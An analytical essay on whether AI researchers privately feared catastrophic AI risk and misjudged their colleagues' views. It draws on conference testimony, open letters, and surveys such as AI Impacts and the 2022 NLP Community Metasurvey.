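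A public event seems to give people the sense of common knowledge without their having to reason through what each person knows about the others' knowledge. In the second study of *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who both saw someone spill coffee. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that the guards' awareness of each other's knowledge went arbitrarily deep. When each guard saw the spill without seeing the other, 17.5% agreed. But the event has to be visibly public. The paper gives the example of residents who watch vandalism through cracks in their curtains. They all know about it, but it is not common knowledge. A statement that researchers read alone, without knowing who else has seen it, would leave them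 in much the same position.

### When a private correction is enough

The best evidence that correcting a group's beliefs about itself can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a 2017 experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35, who attended sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of Riyadh, and the average man knew half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many in their session had agreed, even though the closest guess won a prize.

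Bursztyn and colleagues next showed a random half of the men how the others in their session had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had not seen the answers, 23% chose the service. Seeing the answers raised this share by 9 percentage points, and the rise came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of men who had seen the answers had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives worked outside the home. It also relied on the husbands' reports and lost about a quarter of the men before the follow-up.

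The men who received the correction each saw it on their own phones, and half the room did not see it. The correction therefore created no common knowledge, but it still worked. In a separate experiment, a survey company told some female job-seekers that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. About a third of these women then chose a better-paid job outside the home over similar work at home, compared with 18% of the women who had not heard the figure.

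Private correction probably worked because a husband needs only to believe that his neighbours won't think badly of him, and the chart bears directly on that. He doesn't need other husbands to act at the same time. An AI researcher who fears that colleagues will privately think her foolish is in a similar position, and the climate study suggests that this fear is common among people discussing science. A private email might be enough for her. It would not be enough for someone who fears the company's management and wants safety in numbers, because she needs others to speak too. It also might not help someone who expects colleagues to mock her because they wrongly believe the rest of the field would join in, since those colleagues would have to learn the truth as well.

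The Saudi study also included a national survey, in which men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives were nearly right about other men's views, while those who rarely discussed it were far off. If the same is true in AI, researchers probably judge their colleagues' views most accurately in teams that talk openly about the risks.

### Limits of a signature list

A list of signatures shows how many people signed, but not out of how many. On 28 July 2026, a public letter from AI company employees had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). That many people would be a majority of a workforce of 2,000 but under 6% of one of 20,000. Signatures set a minimum for how many people agree, and those who didn't sign may be worried, unworried or unaware of the letter. A reader who counts them all as unworried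 will still underestimate concern. These limits matter less to someone who only wants enough company to feel safe, because that depends on the number of signatures.

People who choose to sign are also probably more worried than their colleagues, or less exposed to the consequences of saying so. Other researchers learn little from a list if everyone on it was already known for such views, but a few unexpected names can considerably change their view of what their colleagues believe. Anonymous signing makes joining less risky but hides whether any of the signers were unexpected.

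Vague wording attracts more signatures, but leaves readers less sure what the signers agree on. Fortune (2026) described the July letter as "notably careful and slightly vague". In his post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) admired the same quality. The letter called for groundwork that would make it possible to slow AI development later, so people could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. The signatures made support for the groundwork common knowledge, but readers can't tell from them how many signers wanted to slow down immediately.

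People's agreement with a general statement may not show what they think about more specific questions. When researchers asked students at King Saud University the Saudi questions, they largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. But *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. A student who learned that most peers supported women's employment could still be wrong about what they thought of working mothers.

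Finally, signing can be preference falsification. Once a letter is popular in a team, an unworried member may sign to avoid seeming careless. Early signatures are therefore better evidence of private concern than those added after signing has become the easy choice.

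## Testimony about the years before 2023 and the 2015 open letter

Most AI researchers said little in public about catastrophe before 2023, and much of the evidence about their reasons comes from a few people's own accounts. Some of these accounts describe private worry, but more describe researchers who thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about.

### The Asilomar panel of 2008–09

In 2008 and 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a panel on AI's long-term future, which met at Asilomar, California. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) quotes Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who co-organised the panel, recalling the mood: "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." The group asked for more technical work before anyone tried to evaluate the dangers, and decided that near-term problems deserved more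 attention. Its members also worried that the meeting might raise unfounded alarm. David McAllester, who headed the part of the panel on long-term questions, was less relaxed, and told the magazine it would feel like hubris to be 99% certain that the next fifty years would be safe.

Selman's recollection fits sincere lack of concern, but people hiding their doubts from each other could have produced the same mood. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, told The New Yorker he thought academics had avoided the subject because they "don't want to be conflated with flaky, crackpot type of things". The same fear could have led worried researchers to keep quiet, but Bostrom offered it only to explain why so few academics worked on the subject.

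### Puerto Rico, January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and people who studied AI risk full-time. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the organisers, along with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Most of the programme was about jobs, law, and how and when human-level AI might arrive. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt with what might happen if AI systems rapidly improved themselves. Journalists could not attend, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. These rules made it safer to be candid but left few accounts of what people learned about one another.

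Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he stepped off the plane ready for objections to the idea that superintelligent machines are dangerous. Instead, he found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Tegmark had also been ready for trouble, and told The New Yorker that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights.

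Soares and Tegmark both met less resistance than they expected, but neither was a mainstream AI researcher who had misjudged colleagues, and neither described a worried AI researcher discovering that others felt the same. Soares's post also announced a fundraising drive, so he had a reason to stress how much support the cause had gained.

The consensus may also have been new rather than hidden. Between the two meetings, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, overtook older methods of recognising speech and images. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, told The New Yorker that nearly all the contemporaries he talked to had seen progress they did not expect. Someone who sincerely thought in 2009 that human-level AI was remote could have changed their mind by 2015. The participants had also chosen to spend several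 days on the subject, so they were probably more interested in it than colleagues who did not attend.

### What the letter said, and who signed it

The conference resulted in an open letter whose signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now shows more than 11,000 signatures.

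The 2015 open letter mentions the possibility of ending disease and poverty but describes the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". It never mentions extinction, catastrophe or superintelligence. Only the attached list of research priorities, which cites MIRI's work extensively, hints at where the longer-term worry came from.

People with very different views of the risk could therefore sign the letter. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it. But *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, calls LeCun probably the most vocal sceptic of AI risk and quotes his description of the prospect of runaway AI as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

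Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed too, and in 2016 published an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Russell, another signatory, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Two signatories were still arguing in public about whether experts were concerned nearly two years after the letter, so it had probably not made that concern common knowledge. Etzioni's article was consistent with his signature, since the letter asked only for research. He agreed that the field would one day face profound questions, but told The New Yorker that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

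The conference had practical effects. MIRI reported that Elon Musk, impressed by how quickly researchers were turning to the problem, gave $10 million for research grants. Two major machine-learning conferences also planned sessions on AI safety. Such money and prestige can make a subject respectable even if researchers learn nothing new about their colleagues' private views.

### Signs of private worry

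The most direct evidence from the time that senior researchers were hiding concern is a remark by Russell, which Alexander quoted in the 2015 post. Russell had been raising the subject with other academics, and reported finding "senior people in the field who have never publicly evinced any concern before" who privately thought it needed very serious attention. This supports the first part of the claim, that researchers were worried, and shows that some of them had not said so publicly. But Russell did not say how many there were, or whether each thought they were alone. Some may have become worried only recently, and others may have been agreeing politely with an eminent colleague.

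Alexander wrote the post because journalists kept citing the same few sceptics, such as LeCun and Andrew Ng, as proof that real AI researchers were not worried. He replied with a list of twelve prominent figures, including the late Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had made strong public statements about superintelligence or its risks. Not all were worried. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Because Alexander chose people who were already on record, the list could not reveal hidden worry, but it does show that a worried researcher in 2015 would not have been the first to speak publicly.

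Two people on the list hinted at what they believed about their colleagues. McAllester had written on a blog that "Most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Andrew Davison, a robotics professor at Imperial College London, introduced some thoughts about superhuman AI by admitting to "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Both evidently felt outnumbered, and they may have been right about their colleagues, but they spoke anyway.

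Alexander argued in the post that sceptics and believers largely agreed that a few bright people should start preliminary work and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The post did not claim that a worried majority was in hiding. Commentators sometimes contrasted Eric Horvitz, the head of research at Microsoft, with Bill Gates, who was worried about superintelligence. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, reports that Horvitz similarly called the supposed disagreements overblown. If so, people had overestimated how divided the field was. But a researcher can support a little preliminary work without thinking that AI could plausibly cause human extinction.

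Slate Star Codex also provides some support for two other explanations of the silence. Alexander saw little sign that most AI researchers with opinions understood the argument that AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to prepare in time, so some may not have seriously considered the danger. LeCun had warned in 2013 that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades", and inflated expectations had often led to cuts in research budgets. Researchers who feared more cuts had a strategic reason to play down dramatic predictions, including predictions of disaster, whatever their colleagues thought.

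### A taboo in 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes five days of meetings, beginning with a workshop for the institute's grant recipients. Alexander, who attended, wrote in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had pursued an interest in the subject secretly so that his professor would not find out. The postdoc later learned that the professor was also researching it secretly, so that nobody else would find out.

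Of the pre-2023 testimony discussed here, this story comes closest to pluralistic ignorance. The two researchers hid the same interest from each other, and the postdoc was wrong about the professor. But Alexander was repeating a speaker's anecdote about unnamed people, so it is hard to check. A researcher can also be interested in safety research without believing that extinction is plausible. The story also doesn't show whether the professor had misjudged anyone. If most colleagues would have sneered, the professor had a real reason to hide the interest.

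Two years after the 2015 letter, when thousands had signed it, at least one speaker still saw a taboo to break. Alexander thought the Asilomar meeting was helping to break it. The organisers had placed an afternoon on superintelligence among less awkward subjects such as job losses, so attendees could tell their friends they had come for those. Once there, they heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo, to applause, and heard others talk about their lucrative grants. Alexander wrote that the event created common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals with human ones, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

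That was partly a joke, but the possibility is real. Nobody can know something false, so if the agreement did not exist, the meeting had created a shared illusion rather than common knowledge. Many of the researchers there were publicly sceptical about superintelligence. A sceptic who saw the room applaud might have kept quiet, or clapped along in the hope of a grant. Either would have been preference falsification in favour of concern.

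What people were willing to say seems to have changed little, if at all. An NZ Herald article, apparently from around the time of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, still called him "something of an outlier in the AI community" for sounding such alarms. If the senior people he had met by 2015 were still worried, few can have joined him in public. In the book, as TIME retells it, Russell compares the problem to an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and getting an out-of-office reply. The comparison depicts people who have not thought about the danger, rather than people who are afraid to mention it.

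### Researchers who had not been worried

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, was openly unconcerned. In 2019, OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco for academic and industry researchers to discuss the implications of GPT-2, its new language model. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls attending as Google's representative because he saw no serious risk in the model and "wanted to argue their caution was unreasonable". He had never before heard anyone seriously suggest that advanced models might lead to bad outcomes. GPT-2 proved harmless, but Carlini now thinks the people who feared its successors were right.

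Carlini went to the dinner to argue against the worry, so he was not hiding any of his own. He also says that many reasonable researchers still dismiss a wide range of AI risks because the most extreme one sounds like science fiction. If he is right, the subject's odd reputation not only discourages worried people from speaking but can also keep others from becoming worried.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a similar account of his earlier views when he left Google in 2023. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying that a few people had believed AI could become smarter than humans, but "most people thought it was way off". He had thought so too, and had put it at least 30 to 50 years away. His departure suggests that working for an AI company can make it harder to voice concern, but this doesn't explain why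 he was quiet in earlier decades, before he was worried.

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network pioneer, writes that he read a draft of *Human Compatible* and understood its arguments "intellectually". He still thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that AI research was good for society on balance. He was glad that some people studied safety, but went on with his own work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

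When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio at first looked for its failures. Within a couple of months he was impressed and had changed his mind, and by the time of the essay he was 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He says the delay was partly due to self-image, because accepting the danger meant asking whether his life's work had been harmful, and people prefer to brush such thoughts aside. He told TIME how hard it was to realise that work he had thought good for humanity "may actually be catastrophic".

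Bengio's reluctance would have kept him quiet even if he had known exactly what his colleagues thought. He does not mention fearing their reaction. He was avoiding a conclusion about the danger himself, so a confidential survey before 2023 might have recorded him as only mildly concerned. A public statement could still have influenced someone in his position by making the danger harder to dismiss, rather than by correcting a mistaken belief about colleagues' views. But he mainly credits the new AI systems and further reading about safety with changing his mind.

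Other researchers also took the field's scepticism to be real. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classified its forms, looked for its causes and suggested ways to reduce it in the field. This work would have made little sense if most AI researchers had privately been convinced of the risk.

### Memory and selection

Carlini, Hinton and Bengio all described their earlier views after changing their minds. Carlini presents his essay partly as a message to his past self, meant to persuade people who think as he once did, and a sharp contrast between his old and new views helps him do that. It is also easier to admit to having been wrong than to having silently feared a technology while helping to build it. Both motives could lead people to exaggerate how unworried they used to be.

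A remark from 2015 supports Bengio's recollection, though. Alexander quotes LeCun as saying that AI's dangers deserved some thought but that, as Bengio had written, "we have quite a bit of time".

Reports of hidden worry may be biased the other way. Russell was trying to get other academics to take the risk seriously, and saying that many respected people secretly agreed could help him do that. His remark, Soares's account of Puerto Rico and Alexander's notes from Asilomar all have the advantage of dating from the period they describe. But Russell and Alexander were both passing on what they had heard about people they did not name.

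The accounts also come from an unusual group. Journalists seek out famous scientists, particularly ones who have changed their minds. Researchers who kept their worries to themselves in 2016 and still do have left no testimony, and those who were never worried have little reason to write about it. So readers cannot tell from these accounts whether the postdoc's experience or Carlini's was more typical. None of these researchers recorded at the time how many colleagues they thought were worried, so no one can now compare their impressions with the true figure.

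## How worried AI researchers say they are in surveys

Anonymous surveys reach researchers who have never told a journalist what they fear, so these surveys test the first part of the claim better than testimony does. But two results already mentioned seem to contradict each other. In one survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) as their main worry, while 78% in another thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

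### Surveys published since 2025

More than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Support for this policy is only indirect evidence of concern. A researcher might want to slow development to protect jobs, without believing that AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Another might take extinction seriously and still want to continue, for fear that a more careless rival would develop advanced AI first.

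*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that asked directly about worries. The team identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 and collected answers in June and July 2024. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts every survey started. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4.3% of the people invited.

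One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three topics. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Fewer answers mentioned existential risk (3.4%) or alignment and control, the problem of making sure that AI systems do what people want (4.0%).

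These figures depend on how the team divided the topics. If you add existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), you get at most 12%, which is similar to the share for malicious use. But not everyone who mentioned alignment had extinction in mind. One respondent worried about making high-stakes decisions with AI systems that might not share our interests. The 12% could also leave out some people who fear a catastrophe. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, for example, was probably counted under malicious use.

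Even on the widest count, most researchers were mainly worried about something else. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw roughly equal amounts, and 9% saw more risks. It adds that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results are from mid-2024 and may not reflect current opinion.

The 78% figure comes from Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in February 2025 as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Most of them had been invited because they had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The other invitees included about 100 PhD students, some of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Safety researchers made up 9% of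 the sample, so even if all of them agreed with the statement, about 75% of the other respondents must have done so too.

The 78% who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks were not necessarily very worried themselves. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 42% that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 78% and 43% add up to 121%, at least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are overstated.

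In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. The detailed results show that 63% had either never heard of the idea or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Field also had respondents read a short text, such as an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. If most researchers had been undecided, a good argument might have moved them further. The small shift is only weak evidence that many had already made up their minds, because 87 people got past the reading stage and they were split among four texts.

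### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked researchers about human extinction since 2016. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran further surveys in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the 2022 survey had 738 respondents, who had all published at one of two leading conferences. The October 2023 survey added four more venues and had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the researchers contacted.

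Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. The first told them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second was one of three more direct questions, which the survey assigned at random. The 2023 results were:

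| What respondents gave a probability for | Number who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
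| The same outcome as in the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second and third rows can't both be right, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from all AI-related causes together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that naming a specific danger made it seem more likely. These numbers are rough impressions, so a difference of a few points between two surveys may mean little.

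The mean answer to the question in the second row was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is far above the median because a minority gave much higher probabilities than everyone else.

Other surveys have produced lower figures. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, summarised by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI experts in a 2022 forecasting study gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. In another 2022 survey, of language-AI researchers, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That question's wording is the closest to the definition of concern used here, and the survey also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers.

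Whether most researchers were concerned therefore depends on how likely an extremely bad outcome must be to count as plausible. At a 5% threshold, most were: 58% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought such an outcome at least that likely. At a 10% threshold, concerned researchers were a minority on three of the four questions and a bare majority on the other. Both thresholds support the looser claim that many researchers were worried.

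### How 3% and 78% can both be true

Imagine a researcher who works on medical imaging. She thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, probably decades from now. She is almost certain that criminals and governments will misuse it, because they already do. She also finds predictions of near-certain doom silly. Her answers to the surveys might look like this:

| Question | Her answer | Where she appears in the results |
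|---|---|---|
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | People using it to do harm | Among the 10.6% who named malicious use, and not the 3.4% who named existential risk |
| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | Yes | Among the 78% who agreed |
| Are catastrophic risks from AI generally overstated? | Yes | Among the 43% who agreed |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or something similar? | 5% | At the median |
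| How do AI's benefits compare with its risks? | There are more benefits | Among the 54% who said so |

Her answers are consistent. To answer the first question, she has to rank her worries, and people don't usually do that by multiplying each disaster's probability by its death toll. She worries more about something that is happening now. If the surveyors had asked for her three greatest worries, she might have included extinction. People also answer the open question with only what comes to mind, which for most is probably whatever they have recently read or worked on.

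The second question raises the subject for the researcher, who only has to say whether it deserves concern. She can agree because she thinks specialists should look into it, much as someone might want engineers to think about earthquakes without worrying about them personally. "Catastrophic" also covers disasters far short of extinction. The fourth question requires her to give a number even if she has never thought about it before.

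The AI Impacts survey asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme", and 73% did for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how many people answered "extreme", a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came only seventh. Respondents typically gave extinction a 5% chance, but they were more concerned about misuse and misinformation, much as O'Donovan and colleagues found.

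The probability question comes closest to measuring concern as defined here, but the 3% figure may be more useful for explaining silence. A researcher who worries about many other things more than extinction has little reason to talk about it, whatever she believes about her colleagues. If most of those who answered 5% were like her, they could have been quiet simply because other things worried them more.

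Researchers can also share a concern while disapproving of how other people express it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came entirely or largely from misunderstandings of AI research. A worried researcher who hears a colleague complain about public hysteria could easily conclude that the colleague sees no danger, even if the colleague puts the chance of extinction at 5%.

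### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which many researchers doubt. He also thought most respondents would not have done a careful risk analysis before answering.

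Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it never specified how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking experts for predictions at all, arguing that it hides the diversity and uncertainty of their views and leaves no room for people who think about risk differently. Writing for Responsible AI UK, the team said its own results were valuable for what they revealed about researchers' current perceptions of risk, not for their "predictive power". This is a fair objection to treating 5% as a forecast. It matters less for whether researchers privately think extinction is possible, because a poor forecaster's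 answer still shows what that person believes.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies mainly to the first question in the table of 2023 results. A researcher who thinks such machines are impossible would have to imagine them before answering, so their answer could overstate their concern. The three direct questions did not include this assumption, and their median answers were no lower.

Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part on that basis. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

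Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about the topic, so it is hard to argue that activists inflated the result. But the finding also lends some support to Dietterich, because part of the evidence for widespread concern consists of guesses by people who had hardly considered the question.

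Some researchers who answered 5% may have meant "very unlikely". In a study that AI Impacts cites, respondents gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this effect would hold up elsewhere, and argues that anyone who meant a tiny number would have entered 0% or 1%. She concedes that researchers' predictions are inconsistent, that the survey can't show how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that anecdotally AI researchers seem more concerned about other outcomes.

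It's also hard to know what the people who didn't respond think. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suggested that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard, and criticised AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts found that women were less likely than average to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would have raised the figures.

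A moderate response bias could make a concerned minority look like a majority. If researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share would be about 41%, not the survey's 58%. Grace's evidence makes a bias that large unlikely but can't rule it out, because 85% of those invited didn't respond.

Grace thinks the University College London survey has the same problem more severely. It had a lower response rate and reported no attempt to measure nonresponse bias, and its analysis left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they included only people who had consented, which may explain the exclusions. They also acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers.

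Neither survey provides much evidence about the views of staff at frontier AI companies. In the University College London survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Both teams used publications to find people to invite, so employees who build the most capable systems but publish nothing would not have been invited.

### Whether concern rose in 2023

Researchers did not give extremely bad outcomes a higher probability in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 than in that of summer 2022, even though ChatGPT's release and the public statement on extinction risk came between the two. The median stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median could stay the same because people tend to give round numbers, so many of them can move from 10% to 5% without changing it.

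| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The drop from 48% to 38% is too large to be sampling error, since 559 people answered the question in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. New wording is also an unlikely cause, because almost all the 2023 questions were the same as in earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The sample expanded from two publication venues to six, but this probably explains little of the fall, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the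 original two. However, the surveys did not follow the same individuals over time, and newcomers to a fast-growing field may have held different views from those already in it.

In one year, researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, but they did not think disaster any more likely. Support for giving safety research a higher priority grew by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022 but barely changed in 2023. If opinion shifted towards caution, most of the shift came before ChatGPT and the public statement.

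No later round of the series can yet show whether this has changed. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but still described the results as "coming soon" after the paper on the 2023 survey came out in October 2025. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The majority that Sandle reports in favour of slowing or stopping suggests that researchers have since become more cautious, though the two surveys offered different choices and may have reached different kinds of researcher.

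So the typical researcher already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in 2016, when few people in the field spoke publicly about catastrophe. That supports the first link, at least in its looser form. It also means the warnings of 2023 did not follow a general rise in private concern. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried around that time, but two famous scientists can change a public debate without visibly changing the average of 2,778 answers.

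## The 2022 survey that asked language-AI researchers to predict their colleagues' answers

Many AI researchers were privately concerned well before 2023, but it is unclear whether they knew this about each other. In May and June 2022, a survey asked researchers whether they found an AI catastrophe plausible and how many of their colleagues they thought did too. The survey is the most direct test of link 2, the idea that researchers underestimated how many colleagues were worried, and it found that their guesses were about right on average.

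### How the survey worked

The NLP Community Metasurvey surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*) modelled it on surveys of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that a field's received wisdom might rest on "what most people think most people think". Michael and colleagues thought that misjudging colleagues' views could do harm. For example, a young researcher might avoid a topic she considers important because she wrongly believes the field doesn't value it, which is close to link 3.

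Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each of 32 statements. There was no neutral answer, but they could call a statement ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer. After each group of statements, they guessed what share of the field's active authors would agree at least weakly, choosing from five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. To calculate the average guess, the team treated each band as its midpoint, so 20–40% counted as 30%.

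The results cover only the 327 of 480 respondents who belonged to the target group, people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. About 6,323 people met that condition, so roughly 5% of them took part. The team gave $10 to charity for each respondent but offered no reward for accurately predicting colleagues' answers.

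### What respondents guessed

The peer-reviewed version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), gives the average guess and the actual level of agreement for every statement. These are the four about AGI and major risks, followed by four others for comparison:

| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
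| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
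| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from other relevant sciences | 53% | 82% |
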